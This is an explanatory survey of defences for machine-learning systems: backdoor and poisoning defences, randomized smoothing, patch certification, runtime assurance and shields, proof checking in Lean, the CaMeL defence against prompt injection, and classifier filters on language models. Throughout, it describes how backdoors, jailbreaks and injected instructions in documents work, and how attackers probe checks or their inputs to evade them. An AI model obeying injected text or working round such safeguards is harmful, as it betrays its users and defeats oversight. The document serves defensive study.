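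The defender must already have correctly labelled examples of triggered inputs, and collecting them may be the hardest part. They might come from deliberate testing or from analysing past attacks. In one of Kaneko's experiments, an existing method for recovering triggers from a model could supply the labels, but the defender then needed more examples, especially for complex rules. The reconstructed rule could be used to check later inputs, but the learner in these experiments has the same architecture as the attacked model, so the check would hardly be simpler than the model it protects. The theorem doesn't apply to an attacker who edits the weights directly or tampers with the randomness of training, as in the constructions of Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues.

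### Rejecting an input or answering it anyway

A defence can reject a manipulated input or try to return a good answer despite the manipulation. In *A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning*, Gluch and Goldwasser (2025) call these approaches detection and mitigation, and ask whether one is possible whenever the other is.

In one formal setting, an honest trainer produces a model f and gives it to the attacker, who returns a batch of inputs. A detector must flag the batch if f makes too many errors on it, and must rarely flag ordinary batches. A mitigator returns its own answers, which must be mostly right unless it flags the batch. Neither definition requires the attacker's inputs to be slight alterations of ordinary ones. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (2024) uses a similar definition of detection and explains that, to win, an attacker needs inputs that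 the model gets wrong and that nobody can efficiently distinguish from ordinary ones.

For classification, detection is possible exactly when mitigation is. Given a detector, a mitigator can return f's answers along with the detector's flag. Given a mitigator, a detector can compare the mitigator's answers with f's and flag the batch if too many differ. Since each input has only one right label, f is wrong whenever it disagrees with a correct answer from the mitigator. Both conversions are fast, unlike Tramèr's. But the results are not directly comparable, because Gluch and Goldwasser let the mitigator refuse a batch, whereas Tramèr's classifier must always answer.

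Comparing two models' answers doesn't work as a check when a task has many acceptable answers, as writing does. Two good models will usually write different replies to the same question, so a difference between them doesn't indicate an error. Gluch and Goldwasser construct such a task and prove that mitigation is possible for it but detection is not.

Questions in this task have levels of difficulty, and a valid answer to a question at level k is also a question, at a level of at least k + √k, rounded down. A model trained on K examples can answer questions up to about level K. The attacker starts with an easy question and keeps feeding the model's answers back to it until the model fails. With K = 10,000, this takes about 200 steps and ends near level 10,100. Half of all ordinary questions are encrypted in a way that lets a model compute answers without decrypting them, so the attacker encrypts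 the hard question too. No efficient detector can distinguish it from an ordinary encrypted question, even with far more data than the trainer used.

A mitigator doesn't need to recognise the hard question. It collects on the order of √K fresh examples, which here means only hundreds, and uses them to build a slightly stronger model that can answer questions a little beyond level 10,100. The attacker can't reach a higher level because they can query only the weaker model and have too few examples of their own.

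The proof assumes that several advanced cryptographic tools are secure, and nobody would meet this task in practice. It gives a case in which a check that can only accept or reject is provably worse than a fallback model trained on slightly more data, but it doesn't show that attacks on language models are undetectable. The same attack works against every model trained on K examples, so a second model trained on the same amount of data wouldn't protect against it. The defence depends on the additional examples and on keeping the stronger model out of the attacker's reach.

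## Voting over altered copies of the input

Randomized smoothing runs the model on many randomly altered copies of the input, returns the most common answer, and calculates how far an attacker would have to move the input to change that answer. It doesn't have to recognise an attack, which matters because most published detectors fail against attacks designed to evade them. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) put the method in its present form and tightened guarantees that others had proved shortly before.

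### How the vote works

The procedure is a wrapper that treats the classifier as a black box. It sends images and counts labels, and never reads the parameters. For an image x, it does the following:

1. It makes a small batch of copies, adds random bell-curve noise with standard deviation s to every pixel value, and takes the most frequent label as the candidate.
2. It makes a second, larger batch and counts how many copies get the candidate label.
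3. From this count it computes p, a lower confidence bound on the share of all possible noisy copies that would get the label. The bound is too high with probability at most α.
4. If p is 1/2 or less, it abstains. Otherwise it returns the label and a radius R.

R = s · Φ⁻¹(p)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal cumulative function. Φ⁻¹(p) is the point on a standard bell curve with a share p of the area to its left, so Φ⁻¹(0.5) is 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. Distance is the square root of the sum of squared pixel changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The wrapper needs a fresh second batch because the first would overstate the support for a label that won it partly by luck.

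Suppose the second batch has 100 copies, all labeled "stop", and α is 0.001. A label with true share q gets all 100 votes with probability q^100. Setting this equal to 0.001 gives p = 0.933. Φ⁻¹(0.933) is 1.5, so with s = 0.5 the radius is 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75. If one copy had received a different label, the radius would have been about 0.67. With fewer than 66 votes for "stop", the wrapper would have abstained.

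More copies help slowly. With 100,000 unanimous copies, p rises to 0.99993 and the radius only to about 1.9.

### Why the radius holds for any model

The noisy copies form a round cloud of points centred on x. If an attacker shifts the input, the cloud shifts with it. At least a share p of the original cloud is known to get the label "stop", but the locations of the other labels are unknown. The proof therefore assumes the worst arrangement, in which every other label lies beyond a flat boundary that the cloud moves straight towards. Cohen and colleagues show that no other arrangement would take more votes away from "stop".

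Along that direction the cloud is a bell curve of width s, so a boundary with a share p of the cloud on its "stop" side is s · Φ⁻¹(p) from the centre, which is 0.75 in the example. A shift of exactly 0.75 puts the centre on the boundary and ties the vote, and any smaller shift leaves "stop" with a majority. The argument depends only on the vote count, so it covers a network of any size. The guaranteed distance can't be increased without more information about the model, because for any longer shift there is some classifier that would give the same votes on x and then change its answer.

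### What the certificate covers

Under the certificate, the majority answer is the same everywhere within a radius R of the received image. If an attacker moved the image by less than R before it arrived, the original lies within that radius, so the vote gives both the same label.

A certified label may still be wrong. In *Position*, Cullen, Montague and colleagues (2025) imagine a classifier that gives every input the same label with a vote share of 0.75, so all its answers get certificates, but the certificates are useless. They also point out that an adversarial example can have a certificate if the attacker moved the input far enough into the region where the classifier gives the wrong label. An attacker who can see the radii can use them to search for such inputs, so Cullen and colleagues recommend showing the radii only to people with trusted access.

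Changes that look small can be large in the distance used for certification. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers. Changing each by one brightness step out of 255 moves the image by about 1.5, twice the radius in the example. Cullen and colleagues add that certificates of this kind are unlikely to cover rotations or shifts of the image.

An attacker who stays within the radius can't change the majority, but can bring the vote close enough to a tie that the wrapper abstains. The same bell-curve argument shows how large an alteration the wrapper can usually withstand without abstaining. In the example, any alteration smaller than about 0.33 leaves "stop" with at least 80% of the noisy copies, which is almost always enough for an answer. Between 0.33 and 0.75, the majority still can't change, but the wrapper may abstain.

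The failure probability matters too, because an attacker who can submit the same image thousands of times, with fresh noise each time, can keep trying until the check fails.

### What it costs and how accurate it is

In 2019, Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 copies per image to certify their test results, which took 110 seconds for each ImageNet photograph on one graphics card. Prediction alone needs far fewer copies. With 100 copies, prediction took 0.15 seconds, and the wrapper abstained on 12% of ordinary photographs. Using 10,000 copies reduced abstentions to 1%.

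The noise also destroys detail, which lowers accuracy. At a noise level of 0.25, their system labeled 67% of unaltered ImageNet photographs correctly, and 49% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 0.5. At a noise level of 1, it labeled 44% correctly, and 12% both correctly and with a certified radius of at least 3. *Reconcile Certified Robustness and Accuracy for DNN-based Smoothed Majority Vote Classifier* (2025) cites a finding that smoothing shrinks the regions belonging to some labels, which leaves some classes less accurate than others.

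Classifiers perform poorly on noisy inputs unless they were trained on them. *Beyond Classification* (2025) describes a newer approach in which a diffusion model, a network trained to remove noise from images, cleans each noisy copy before an off-the-shelf classifier labels it. *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* (2025) builds on this approach with a classifier that correctly labels 88.6% of ordinary ImageNet photographs, but the paper computes certificates for only 250 of them. Cleaning also introduces errors, especially at larger radii. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trains the classifier to tolerate these errors, which raised certified accuracy on MNIST digits at a radius of 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

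The highest recent figures need more caution. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) measures distance as the sum of the absolute pixel changes. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, it reports certified accuracy of 86.1% at a distance of 0.5 and 81.0% at 3, compared with 69.8% and 29.2% for the best earlier method it tested. The new method is also nearly ten times faster, because it replaces the model near each input with a linear approximation instead of relying on votes alone. Cohen's proof assumes nothing about the model, but these certificates are only as reliable as the approximation. An attacker would look for inputs where the approximation is poor.

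### Patches on an image

A sticker changes an image by far more than any of these radii. A square patch 32 pixels wide covers 2% of a square image 224 pixels wide, but it can change 3,072 pixel values from one extreme to the other, a distance of up to 55. *PatchCleanser* (2021) hides parts of the image instead of adding noise, and it also works with any classifier.

It needs a set of masks such that at least one mask hides the whole patch, wherever the patch is. If the masks start every t pixels, *PatchCURE* (2023) gives their minimum width as the patch width plus t − 1. For a 32-pixel patch and masks that start every 33 pixels, this is 64 pixels, and six positions in each direction make 36 masks. The procedure has two rounds:

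1. Classify 36 copies of the image, each with one mask. If all the labels agree, return that label.
2. Otherwise, take each copy that disagrees with the majority and add every possible second mask. If its label never changes, return that label. If no copy passes, return the majority label.

Suppose the classifier labels the clean image correctly under every pair of masks. One of the 36 masked copies of the patched image hides the patch completely, so it looks the same as a masked clean image and gets the right label. If all the copies get the same label, that label is therefore right. If they don't, a copy with a wrong label can't pass the second round, because one of the second masks hides the patch and restores the right label. A minority copy that hides the patch does pass. The method therefore always returns the right label, whatever the attacker prints on the patch. Testing whether an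 image meets the condition takes 666 runs of the model, one for each mask and each pair.

*A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that on ImageNet, with a patch covering 2% of the image, PatchCleanser classified 83.9% of clean images correctly and certified 62.1%. In *CertMask*, Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025) claim to certify 75.5% with a single round of masking. Their masks hide every possible patch position six times. If the copies disagree, the system returns a label that appears exactly six times, or the majority label if there is none. Their theorems cover the placement of the masks but not this vote. If an attacker's patch leaves one extra copy with the right label, that label gets seven votes and the system could return a wrong label that has the majority, so the 75.5% figure is better read as a claim than as a guarantee.

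Double masking has another weakness as a check at prediction time. Developers can test its condition on their own clean images, but a deployed system receives images that may already carry a patch. In *MRCert*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) prove that an image misclassified due to a patch can never pass the usual test, because the copy that hides the patch gets a different label from the unmasked image. Their method uses up to four masks and can certify such images. They attacked 500 ImageNet images with 32-pixel patches. Of the images that the patch caused the model to misclassify, their method gave 24.8% the right label with a certificate, while PatchCURE, a faster relative of PatchCleanser, could certify none. On clean images, PatchCURE certified more, 53.4% against 39.5%, and the two methods had nearly equal ordinary accuracy.

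Detecting an attack is easier than recovering the correct label. *Toward Patch Robustness Certification and Detection for Deep Learning Systems* (2025) reports certified detection on 70.1% to 73.6% of ImageNet images for patches of the same size, depending on the network. Detection also causes false alarms on clean images.

### Poisoned training data

Voting can also protect against an attacker who tampers with training data, if each training example can influence only one voter. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) divides the training set into k separate parts using a hash function, a fixed rule that turns any example into a number. One model is trained on each part, and the k models vote on every new input.

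Adding or deleting one training example changes only one part of the training data, and so at most one vote. Suppose 250 models vote, with 180 for "benign" and 40 for "malicious". Each corrupted model can move one vote from "benign" to "malicious", which narrows the gap of 140 by two. After 69 additions or deletions, "benign" still wins by at least 111 to 109. The guarantee is specific to each input. It holds even if the input contains a backdoor trigger, because a certified answer is the one that models trained on clean data would have given. It doesn't cover tampering with the finished models.

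Splitting the training set into more parts gives more voters, but each voter learns from less data. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) estimates the largest useful number of models by dividing the size of the training set by the number of examples the task needs. For 50,000 training examples and a task that needs 500, the estimate is about 100 models. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes that the same ratio limits every defence, up to a constant factor. If so, little is left to gain beyond improvements like *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022), which reuses each example in several models. An operator must also train and run every model, which seems impractical for the largest language models.

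### Whether the certificates reach language models

Text can't be made slightly noisy the way pixels can, because each token is an entry in a fixed list. *Provable Defense Framework for LLM Jailbreaks via Noise-Augumented Alignment* (Cheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's safety training. The defense hides a random selection of the user's tokens in each copy of a prompt, then takes a vote across the copies on whether to refuse it.

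If the user's text has N tokens, each copy keeps k of them, and the attacker replaces r, a copy contains none of the replaced tokens with probability:

ρ = C(N − r, k) / C(N, k)

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from N. The attacker controls every copy that contains a replaced token, and ρ is the share of copies that contain none. The paper's proof shows that the leading answer is safe if its lead over the next one, as a share of all copies, exceeds 2 − 2ρ. The theorem and the algorithm require only a lead above 1 − 2ρ, so the paper's certified radii can't be relied on. At the recommended setting, each copy keeps 70% of the tokens, so one replaced token appears in 70% of the copies, and no vote that treats the model as a black box can guarantee the outcome.

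The condition in the proof can hold only if more than half of the copies omit every replaced token. If each copy keeps 10% of the tokens, this limits the proof to at most six replacements. At that setting, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, was 34.2%, compared with 68.3% when the copies kept 90%. Cheng and colleagues report that the 70% setting cut the success rate of one automated attack from 84.2% to 1.2%, but this is a measurement against a known attack.

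SmoothLLM, an earlier defence, changes random characters in each copy and uses a separate judge to decide which replies are harmful. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives SmoothLLM's certificate as the probability that at least half of the copies resist the attack. With ten copies, this is 83% if each copy resists with probability 0.6, and above 99.9% if each resists with probability 0.9. The calculation assumes that an attack always fails once a certain number of its characters have changed. *Towards Realistic Guarantees* (2025) finds that this rarely holds, because success rates fall gradually as more characters change. It proposes a weaker assumption, fitted to two known kinds of attack, but the resulting guarantee does not cover a new attack that survives such changes more often.

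The amount of computation is also an obstacle. *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025), which applies smoothing to models that take both images and text, reports that smoothing usually requires tens to hundreds of thousands of noisy copies per input, and studies how much certification suffers with fewer. Long written answers also rarely match word for word, so a vote requires sorting them into a few categories, and the certificate then covers only the category.

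The method is easier to apply to a language model when the model only has to pick a label and its input contains numbers to which noise can be added. *Traffic-Aware Randomized Smoothing for LLM-Based Network Intrusion Detection* (2026) applies it to a detector of network attacks. In its tests, the smoothed detector resisted attacks more often than its certificates guaranteed, by up to 30 percentage points. That is consistent with a sound certificate, but the attacks were designed against a different, simpler model, so stronger attacks might narrow the gap.

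## Testing outputs against written rules and proofs

A check is strongest when somebody can write down the property an output must have and test for it with a short program. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses sorting as an example. Suppose engineers have proved a slow sorting program correct but can't verify a fast, complicated one. They run the two programs in separate virtual machines so a fault in one can't damage the other. The fast program can rearrange the list only through a small verified component that has no operation for adding, changing or deleting an entry. The output therefore has the right entries, and only its order needs checking. If the order is wrong or the fast program misses a deadline, the slow program sorts the list instead.

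This system returns a correctly sorted list whatever the fast program does, and Sha notes that a person could even replace the fast program. It also protects availability, because the wait is never much longer than the deadline plus the slow program's running time. By contrast, a certifying algorithm with no fallback can leave the user without an answer.

### The Simplex architecture

A moving machine is harder to check, because often nobody can say whether a particular steering command is correct. Sha's solution is to check the state the command would lead to. A command of unknown quality is safe to execute if a simpler controller could still recover from that state. His Simplex architecture has a complex controller that normally runs the machine, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and decision logic that switches between them. The logic rejects any command that might lead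 to instability and accepts all others.

Sha's real-world example is the Boeing 777, which has a sophisticated flight controller written for that aircraft and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. While the sophisticated controller is in use, the aircraft should stay within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle. Neither controller was learned from data, but the argument doesn't depend on how engineers produced the complex one. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes Simplex as the run-time layer for machines with learned components, because completely verifying realistic machines of this kind remains infeasible.

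The switch to the simple controller has to happen early. In slides on Sha's 2001 article, both titled *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, Foo compares a late switch to braking just before a car hits a wall. Engineers list the machine's physical and safety limits, then find a smaller set of states within them, the recovery region, from which the simple controller can bring the machine back without crossing a limit. The logic switches at the edge of that region.

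The slides also give Sha's argument for building a simple core instead of several complex programs that vote. In his model, a program works with probability e^(−C/E), where C is its complexity and E is the effort spent developing it. With C = 1 and E = 10, a single program works 90% of the time. If three teams split that effort equally, each of their programs works only 74% of the time, and a majority vote is right 83% of the time even if the programs fail independently. If a perfect test of each output replaces the vote, only one of the three programs has to work, and the chance of a correct output rises to 98%. Real programs rarely fail independently and real tests are rarely perfect, so the numbers are only illustrative, but they show how much the benefit of a second program depends on a good test.

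### A braking rule

Suppose a car's learned planner proposes an action every 0.1 seconds, and the simple controller does nothing but brake. Braking slows the car by 6 m/s² and takes 0.5 seconds to begin. From a speed v, the car therefore needs this distance to stop:

d(v) = 0.5v + v²/(2 × 6)

A car moving at 20 m/s travels 10 m during the half-second delay before braking and 33.3 m while braking, so it needs about 43 m to stop. The rule blocks any action that would leave less clear road than that.

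If the car is moving at 20 m/s with 46 m of clear road and the planner proposes accelerating at 2 m/s², a tenth of a second later the car would be moving at 20.2 m/s with 43.99 m left. It would need 44.1 m to stop, so the check rejects the action. Holding the speed at 20 m/s would leave 44 m, which is enough, so the check accepts that action. At the next step, holding the speed would leave only 42 m, so the check rejects it, and the car brakes and stops with about 0.7 m to spare. The check takes a few lines of code, however large the planner is.

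The guarantee holds only if the car can brake as hard as the check assumes. On a wet road where the car can slow by only 3 m/s², it needs 77 m to stop from 20 m/s. A check that assumes 6 m/s² would trigger braking 44 m from the obstacle, and the car would hit it at 14 m/s, about 50 km/h. Engineers could use the lower figure in the rule, but then the car would have to keep 77 m clear on dry roads too.

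Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, address this trade-off for path-following mobile robots. The complex controller can use only states certified as recoverable, so an estimate of that region that is too small restricts it unnecessarily. Their system computes the region during operation for the current conditions and can choose among several backup controllers. They report that it kept the robot safe when they injected faults and when the complex controller was a model trained to imitate demonstrations.

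### Verifying the backup, or verifying its plan

Engineers disagree on how much they need to prove about the backup controller. According to *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021), some extensively verify the backup, the monitor and the switching logic before use. Others require no proof about the backup and test its plans while the system runs.

*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) takes the second approach. Many controllers that work well in practice, including neural networks, are difficult to verify in advance, so the architecture checks safety at run time without looking inside either of its two controllers. It can always fall back on the last recovery plan that passed its test. In one case study, neural networks control groups of simulated F-16 aircraft and sometimes issue unsafe commands,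 but the architecture provably prevents collisions.

This makes the backup easier to build but moves work into the run-time check, which must predict the result of each plan quickly and accurately. It also limits the proof to ruling out collisions. A poor backup can't cause one, but it may produce so few acceptable plans that the system makes little progress.

In the traditional Simplex design, the simple controller keeps control permanently after a switch. Phan, Grosu and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Simplex Architecture*, let the learned controller take over again and retrain it on the situations that triggered the switch. They tested this on a ground rover among obstacles and on a neural controller for an artificial pancreas, where leaving a patient on the simple controller permanently would lose most of the benefit of the learned one.

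### Shields for learned controllers

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward. A shield is a check that stops the agent from taking unsafe actions, both during and after training. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) describes a shield that can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice. Either way, the shield should interfere only when an action could endanger safety.

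Engineers compute a shield from a written safety rule and a simplified model of the surroundings. Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues (2025), in *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, explain the method with a drone that flies over a grid of cells, some of which contain buildings. The wind may push the drone diagonally to the north-east. The computation treats the wind as an opponent that always makes the worst choice:

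1. Mark every cell with a building as unsafe.
2. Mark a cell as dangerous if, whatever the drone does there, the wind can push it into an unsafe or dangerous cell.
3. Repeat step 2 until no new cells qualify.

The shield then allows only actions that keep the drone out of the marked cells. Suppose the drone can fly only north or east, and there is a wall of buildings to the east. A cell beside the wall is dangerous because flying east hits a building, and wind can push the drone into one as it flies north. The cells one column further west are then dangerous too, even though no single move from there can hit a building. Either move can take the drone into a cell beside the wall. The computation takes time proportional to the size of the model. Könighofer and colleagues report that current methods can handle environments with billions of states, because the model can leave out details that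 don't affect safety, such as the drone's destination.

A worst-case shield may forbid almost everything, so engineers sometimes use probabilities instead. A probabilistic shield allows an action if the agent could still keep the risk of an accident over the next few steps within a limit ε. The total risk can still exceed ε, as Könighofer and colleagues show with a small example. With a limit of 10%, an agent has four steps, and at each one it can take either a safe action or one with a 10% chance of disaster. The shield allows the risky action every time, because the agent could take the safe action from then on. An agent that always takes the risky action has a 34% chance of disaster. The shield could keep a record of the risks already taken, but such shields tend to be overcautious and hard to compute.

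In one experiment, a drone had to deliver a package while a second drone tried to collide with it. The shielded agent never broke the safety rule and learned the task in a fraction of the time the unshielded agent took. The unshielded agent eventually earned a similar reward, but collided many times while learning. In another experiment, wind displaced the drone with a probability of 5%, and the shields allowed a risk of 0%, 3% or 5% over 20 steps. The 3% and 5% shields led to faster learning and higher rewards than either no shield or the 0% shield, which sent the drone on a long detour around a building.

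A shield must also have a safe action available in every state the system can reach. *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this property realizability and gives a method for proving it in advance. Without such a proof, or when the real world differs from the model, the designers need an emergency action. Könighofer and colleagues suggest braking, landing or taking the least risky action available.

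### Monitoring a learned certificate

Engineers can use a barrier function to prove that a controller is safe. The function assigns a number to every state of the system. The number must be zero or more in every starting state and negative in every unsafe state, and the controller must never let it fall below zero. A system that meets these conditions can't reach an unsafe state. Barrier functions are hard to design by hand, so researchers now train neural networks to serve as barrier functions, but a trained network may violate the conditions in some states.

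Verifying the network everywhere is slow because the number of points to check grows exponentially with the number of state variables. At 100 points per variable, a grid over six variables has a trillion points, while a single path through the same space needs about 100. In *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025) therefore check only the region the system could reach soon. Their monitor needs a model of the system and the limits on the controller's commands, but not access to the controller's internals.

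The check needs time to run, and the system keeps moving meanwhile. Suppose the monitor observes the system every ε seconds and the emergency response needs h seconds of warning. The monitor is sound if it meets this condition:

at each observation, verify the next 2ε + h seconds, and finish within ε seconds

A result arrives ε seconds after an observation and has to remain valid until the next result arrives, up to ε seconds later. The system still needs h seconds of warning at that point, so the monitor must verify the 2ε + h seconds following the observation. With ε = 0.1 and h = 5, it must verify the next 5.2 seconds in less than 0.1 seconds.

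Henzinger and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated satellite approaching another, with a control interval of 0.1 seconds. For one network, with eight layers of 16 units, a tool that verifies the whole space had no answer after two hours. The monitor took less than 16 milliseconds per step on average, even when it looked 20 seconds ahead. But the theorem requires every check to finish in time, so an average can't establish the guarantee. They note that the work increases near the boundary of the certified region, where the monitor has more pieces of the network to verify. A late answer would also do the most harm there.

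The monitor also raises more warnings when it looks further ahead. For a network that breaks the conditions in some places, it flagged 5 of 323 test runs when it looked 4 seconds ahead and 181 when it looked 20 seconds ahead. Many of those warnings may have concerned states the satellite would never have reached, because the predicted region grows as the monitor looks further ahead.

### Checks that have flown

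The most detailed flight results for this kind of check come from a test with a human pilot. Singletary, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky*, installed a system called Guardrails on the X-62 VISTA, a modified F-16 fighter that the US Air Force uses to test flight controllers. Guardrails predicts what would happen if the aircraft began a backup manoeuvre now, usually a level turn of 180 degrees. It finds the smallest margin h between the predicted path and any limit, and blends the pilot's command with the backup command:

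command = (1 − λ) × pilot + λ × backup, where λ = e^(−βh)

The engineers choose the constant β. If β is 1, the backup supplies 5% of the command when the margin is 3, 90% when it is 0.1, and all of it when it is zero. This blending avoids the sudden handover of the Simplex design.

Singletary and colleagues completed all 14 test points over five flights in September 2024. They told the pilot to try to break the limits, which included a floor of 18,700 feet, a ceiling of 22,700 feet and a boundary on the map. The aircraft respected the altitude limits and the boundary, but it exceeded its acceleration limits by fractions of a g, because Guardrails used a simplified model of how the aircraft responds to commands. The aircraft also bobbed up and down when the pilot kept pushing against an altitude limit, and Guardrails intervened further from the floor than it needed to. The mathematical guarantee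 applies to the simplified model, so it doesn't rule out these overshoots in the real aircraft.

Learned controllers have flown the same aircraft under older protections. The Air Current reports that the X-62's system of "safety trips", first proved in the late 1990s, monitors more than 200 limits and did not change when the aircraft received machine-learning models. According to Edwards Air Force Base, safety pilots on board could disengage the AI but did not have to use the safety switch. The flights went well, but they provide little evidence about how well the switch works because nobody used it.

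Bowers and Thomas (2024), in *STPA Applied to a Neural Network-Controlled Aircraft*, looked for gaps in such protections before a flight. In July 2023, agents trained by reinforcement learning flew an XQ-58A, a large uncrewed aircraft. The aircraft disabled the agent if speed or altitude went outside a set range, and command limiters kept each command between a minimum and a maximum. A remote pilot could also disable the agent at any time. Bowers and Thomas assumed that the agent could do anything at any moment and asked whether these protections would be enough.

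Bowers and Thomas found that the limiters would not stop an unsafe combination of commands that were each within their limits. The limiters also had no memory, so an agent could send commands that swung back and forth ever more widely. The test team could not easily change the speed and altitude ranges, so they could not test the automatic cut-off without flying the aircraft to its real limits. The remote pilot had no direct indication of whether the agent was in control. Bowers and Thomas judged the protections effective but imperfect, and recommended doing this kind of analysis during design, when engineers can still fix the problems properly.

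### Proofs that a small kernel can verify

Problems with sensors and models of the world matter least in mathematics. In a proof assistant such as Lean, someone writes a statement in a formal language, and the proof is a text in the same language. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from earlier steps by fixed rules. The check is the same whether a person, a language model or a blind search found the proof. A clever but wrong argument cannot get a false theorem accepted unless the kernel has a fault.

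Formal proofs can also confirm that a number is prime, which multiplication can't do. A proof for 8,053 can list the remainder after division by each of the 24 primes up to 89 and include the argument that any composite number has a prime factor no larger than its square root. The kernel then checks the argument and the 24 divisions.

In October 2026, OpenAI made the largest recent use of this method by publishing 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* (OpenAI, 2026) presents the collection, which includes Lean proofs for many of the results. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (The Next Web, 2026) mentions a new result on where the Riemann zeta function can't be zero and a proof of the Hodge conjecture for CM abelian varieties, a family of geometric objects.

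When a result has a Lean proof, a reader has to confirm that the formal statement means what the manuscript claims, but doesn't have to trust the model's reasoning. For example, Lean's subtraction for whole numbers gives 0 for 2 − 3 because these numbers can't be negative. Someone who forgets this can prove a theorem that differs from the intended one. A mistake in a definition can also make it impossible for any object to satisfy it. Any claim about all such objects is then true, and Lean will accept a proof of it.

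A person therefore has to read the statement and every definition it depends on. For a claim about prime numbers, this takes a minute. The Hodge conjecture depends on many definitions from geometry, and only specialists can tell whether a formal version states it correctly. Reading a statement is still far less work than reading a proof of hundreds of pages.

The results without formal proofs have no such protection. OpenAI acknowledges that they could contain errors, and mathematicians will have to check them in the usual way. This is slow and few people are qualified to do it, so some of the manuscripts could remain unconfirmed for a long time.

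### Rules on what an agent may do

A language-model agent is a model that can take actions, such as sending email or moving files. It reads its user's instructions and the documents it works on as one stream of text, so an attacker can hide instructions in a document and the agent may follow them, which is called prompt injection. A rule that limits what any untrusted text can cause is much easier to write than one that recognises every malicious text.

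*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called CaMeL that works this way. Suppose a user asks an agent to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and an attacker has edited the meeting notes.

1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program: fetch the notes, find Bob's address and the name of the document in them, fetch the document, and send it.
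2. A second language model reads the notes and extracts the address and the name. It can't use any tools.
3. An ordinary program, the interpreter, runs the steps and records where each value came from.
4. Before each action, the interpreter applies written rules to these records. A rule might allow the document to go only to people who already have access to it, and ask the user in other cases.

The attacker can't add a step, because the model that wrote the program had no access to the notes. They can still replace Bob's address with their own, which the rule in step 4 is meant to catch. The interpreter and the rules are conventional code, so the protection doesn't depend on either model resisting manipulation.

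Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a set of tasks for agents that includes prompt injections. It completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee, compared with 84% for a system without the defence. Some loss is unavoidable with this design. For example, if a user asks an agent to do whatever an email requests, nobody can write the program before reading the email. Somebody also has to write the rules for each tool, and if strict rules make the agent keep asking for permission, users may start to approve everything.

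The guarantee covers the agent's actions but not the content of its answers. If a user asks for a summary of a web page that contains a lie, the agent may repeat the lie without breaking any rule. An attacker who knows the rules would look for ways to do harm through permitted actions, such as persuading Bob's colleague, who already has access to the document, to pass it on.

### What a rule takes as given

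Every rule in these systems relies on a description of the situation that someone or something else supplies. Könighofer and colleagues point out that a shield can keep a system from ever reaching a state marked "collision", but can't ensure that a vision system has classified an object correctly. Under the braking rule, if the sensors report an obstacle 10 m further away than it is, the car starts braking 33 m from the obstacle instead of 43 m and hits it at about 11 m/s.

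An attacker who can't get past the rule can attack its inputs instead. If the car finds obstacles with a learned detector, a sticker that hides an obstacle from the detector defeats the braking rule without any attack on the planner. Engineers can make this harder by giving the rule its own source of information, such as a radar that measures distance without recognising the object. This separation matters as much as the rule itself, because if the rule and the planner use the same camera, the same errors will affect both.

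## Small classifiers that filter large language models

CaMeL's rules can stop an agent from emailing a document to a stranger, but they don't limit what the agent writes in its answers, and nobody knows how to write an exact rule that would. A company may want its language model to explain school chemistry but refuse to help anyone make a chemical weapon. Both kinds of answer use the same vocabulary and many of the same facts, but they differ in what a reader could do with them, and no short program can compute that from the words. Correctness is just as hard to test outside mathematics. Lean's kernel can check a proof, but a paragraph about the causes of a war has no formal statement to check it against.

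Developers train a second, smaller model, called a classifier, to judge whether a text is harmful. The classifier gives the text a score, and the system blocks the text if the score passes a threshold. An accepted text may still be harmful, because acceptance means only that it didn't look enough like the harmful examples in the classifier's training data. The classifier is simpler than the model it guards, but still too complex for anyone to read its parameters and list the texts it will miss, so its developers have to estimate its error rates by experiment.

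Written rules can still shape the training data. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, trains a filter using a "constitution", a plain-English list of permitted and restricted kinds of content. For chemical weapons, permitted content includes listing common medications and explaining high-school chemistry, and restricted content includes acquiring or purifying restricted chemicals. A language model writes sample questions and answers for each kind. The developers translate and paraphrase these samples, apply known jailbreak techniques to them, and train the filter on the results. When a new danger appears, they edit the list and generate new examples. Readers can learn from the list what the filter should block, but not whether it actually blocks it.

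### Where a filter can sit

A prompt filter checks the user's message before the model answers it. Blocking a message at this point avoids the computation needed to generate an answer, but the filter has to predict how the model would respond.

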